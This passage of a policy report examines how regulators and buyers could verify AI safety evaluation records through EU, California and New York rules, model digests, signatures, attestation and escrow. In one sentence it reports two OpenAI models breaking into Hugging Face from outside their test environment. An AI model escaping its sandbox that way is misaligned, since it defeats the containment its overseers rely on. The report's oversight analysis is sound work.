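| Score | All results relevant to the risk, compared across model versions and settings |

Five examples are too few to check a score. If the developer had counted harmful answers as refusals in 50 of the 500 transcripts, a random sample of five would include at least one of those 50 only about 41 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but the developer chooses them, and a dishonest developer could leave out the miscounted answers. If the report contained the root of a hash tree of all 500 transcripts, the AI Office could choose which transcripts to see and check that it had received the original answers.

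The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter doesn't expressly require the developer to keep every transcript for that long.

The AI Office sees the whole report, except anything national security law requires the developer to remove. The public may get only a summary without commercially sensitive details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A hospital might therefore read that the model usually refuses such requests, but not learn the temperature or the labelling rule.

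Outside evaluators get much more. The developer must normally have independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. It must give them "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal activations and a version with few or no safety measures. They also get relevant test sets and earlier results. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The chapter does not specify what counts as adequate in a particular case.

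Without the evaluators' permission, the developer may not store or analyse their requests or the model's answers. Evaluators can't easily check that the developer keeps this promise, but a TEE, as in the double-blind trial with Gemini, could largely enforce it.

### Protection from "unintended alterations"

The safety chapter doesn't require anyone to sign or hash a test record. A developer that updates its Model Report must add a version number, a date and a list of changes, but it writes that list itself.

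The Code's separate chapter on general documentation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, comes closer to requiring protection against tampering. Developers must control this documentation for "quality and integrity" and protect it from "unintended alterations". "Unintended" describes accidental damage to a file better than an employee deliberately changing a figure from 440 to 470. The chapter encourages developers to follow established technical standards but names none. The documents it covers describe the model's design and training more than its safety tests.

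These documents do have a place for a model digest. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has an entry called "model authenticity" for evidence of where the model comes from, "where available". The form's examples are a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, and a web address if it offers the model as a service. A web address is nearly useless as evidence because it stays the same when the developer puts a different model behind it. The form marks the entry as information for authorities, not for companies that build on the model, so a hospital's software supplier would have no automatic right to the digest even if the developer had recorded one.

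Attestation also appears in the safety chapter, but as protection against theft. Developers should use attested TEEs "as appropriate" to keep intruders away from unreleased weights while a model is running. A developer that installs this hardware for security would already have part of what it needs for an attested evaluation.

### What the Commission may inspect

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

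The AI Office usually starts by asking for documents. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU.

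The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have.

An inspector with this access could hash the weights on the machines that serve the public, which no customer can do. But the inspector needs something to compare the result with. If the developer tested its model in March and recorded no digest, an inspector who arrives in September can establish which weights are in service, but may have only the developer's word that they are the ones it tested. A one-line digest in the Model Report would solve this.

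The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging during an evaluation, so that the developer doesn't learn the test. The Commission may then hold the only record of the model's answers. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can see the documents mentioned in them. It might reasonably want proof that nobody has edited the transcripts since the test. Tamper-evident records could therefore protect developers from regulators as well.

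The same regulation has the clearest signature requirement of any of these rules. Anyone who sends documents digitally in these evaluations and proceedings must add a qualified electronic signature, the EU's highest legal grade. If the Commission can't verify the signature, it treats the document as not received. As with any signature, a validly signed document would pass this check even if it reported an invented score of 470.

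### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The main section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires these large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may publish these summaries in a system card, the report that developers commonly release with a new model.

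SB 53 requires less detail than the EU Code. The section doesn't require developers to publish test settings or example answers, or to keep transcripts. If a developer removes information from a published document, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Companies send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. These summaries stay confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted section doesn't require them.

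The law has stronger rules against lying. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This could apply to a developer that invents a score, and might also apply to one that runs a test twenty times and advertises only the best result, because a true statement can still mislead. But a prosecutor would need evidence of the other nineteen runs, and the section doesn't require the developer to keep it. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a large company. The EU could fine one with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

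Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The bill the legislature passed that June went further on test records, requiring developers to keep enough detail for a third party to replicate their tests, for as long as the model was in service plus five years. Because of the amendments, that wording isn't a reliable guide to what developers must keep now. Neither the June bill nor the main section of SB 53 calls for signatures, attestation or ledgers.

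### What system cards contain now

Developers seem to do no more than the rules require. There is no well-known example from 2026 of a system card, or of an evaluation report from a government AI institute, that includes a digest of the tested model, a signature over the results or a ledger entry. These reports usually identify the model by name. The closest examples are NVIDIA, which signs its model files but not their scores, and Apple, which logs its server software but no test results.

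Outsiders could fill a small part of this gap without the developer's help. A library or a journalist could hash each system card on the day it appears, sign a statement containing the digest and register it on a ledger. Anyone could then detect a later edit to the card, though this wouldn't help with test data the developer never published.

### The case for relying on auditors and the law

Developers are arguably right not to bother with cryptographic records. An auditor inside the company can rerun the test, question the staff and search internal logs for the other nineteen attempts, while a cryptographic record contains only what somebody chose to put in it. And if a contract or law penalizes false statements, the developer has a reason to be honest whether or not it signs anything.

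On this view, cryptography also protects the part of the record that people rarely dispute. The Llama 4 affair was about which model Meta had entered and how clearly it had said so, and nobody accused Meta or LMArena of altering the votes. Researchers who criticise a safety test usually object that it was too easy or that the model had seen the questions, and preserving the test's record doesn't answer either objection.

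Audits differ greatly in depth, so calling a result "audited" can tell a reader as little as calling it "attested". In January 2026 Miles Brundage and other auditing researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences visible. The levels range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor at the lower end might accept the developer's test logs as genuine, but one at the upper end would need independent evidence of which model ran, which hardware attestation might provide.

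### People without access

The main objection to relying on auditors is that their access doesn't help anyone who distrusts them or can't see their findings. The AI Office may satisfy itself that a model refused 470 requests, but confidentiality rules limit what it can show to others. A developer might be willing to delay a risky release only if its competitors did the same, but it has no right to inspect those competitors. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has a right to inspect the other country's developers. Each would need evidence it could check for itself, because an assurance from the other side's inspector would probably not be enough.

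Regulators also have limited capacity. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years if the Commission didn't update it. Regulators also need to know when to investigate. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

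Cryptographic evidence still depends on institutions to choose the test, approve the test program and punish lies. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms for governing models in service already rely on commercial technology, but considers them ready only if the company running the model cooperates. A company that misstates which model it serves, or interferes with the attestation, is a separate and harder problem.

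The auditors' case seems stronger than the case for cryptography only for a regulator that can already inspect on site. The AI Office should probably start with the easiest step, which is to require a model digest and the root of the transcripts in every Model Report. Both are short enough to print and would make its inspections more useful. Rivals and foreign governments would need evidence from hardware or proofs, which is harder to produce.

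### Putting a copy of the model in escrow

Some supporters of public checking want to let everyone rerun the tests eventually. Under one such plan, the developer would include a digest in the name of every model version it deploys. It would run the tests for its system card inside a TEE, which would record the complete transcripts. It would then place an identical copy of the model in escrow with a third party until an agreed condition is met. For example, the copy could be released once freely available models have overtaken it on every tracked risk, since releasing it would then add little danger. Anyone could then hash the released model and repeat the test. In the meantime, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm particular answers.

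Unlike most of the other methods, this would eventually let outsiders study the model itself and try requests that nobody had thought of in March. They could find, for instance, that the model refused the 500 test requests but answered slightly reworded ones.

The escrow holder's collection of valuable weights would be an obvious target for thieves. Somebody would have to decide when an old model had lost its commercial value, and developers might never agree that it had. Nobody could recall weights published too early. Repeating the test exactly also requires software that gives the same answer every time, which graphics chips don't guarantee.

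The delay also weakens the deterrent. The Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, although an investigation can extend that period. If a model left escrow after six years, a false score could be discovered too late to punish.

### Who might ask for a record

If legislators don't require better records, public bodies could still make them a condition of purchase, and insurers could make them a condition of cover. Developers may also want a way to show that an answer came from their model, since competitors train cheaper models on copied answers.

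Evaluation records would be more valuable to such buyers as part of a longer chain of statements. For a medical chatbot, one doctor might sign a statement that the developer used their textbook chapter in training. Another might sign that they reviewed 100 of the chatbot's answers and found them up to professional standards. The developer would sign each answer, and the company behind a health app would state which model it used. If all these statements contained the same model digest or linked one digest to the next, a hospital could follow them from the app back to the evaluation. The signatures wouldn't show that the reviewing doctor was careful. The work would also cost money, which is probably the main reason it isn't common.

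Even before the whole chain is in place, a hospital could use its next contract to require the supplier to provide the digest of the tested model, a signed record of every run of the agreed test, and notice before the model changes. It could also reserve the right to send an auditor to compare the digest with the files in use.
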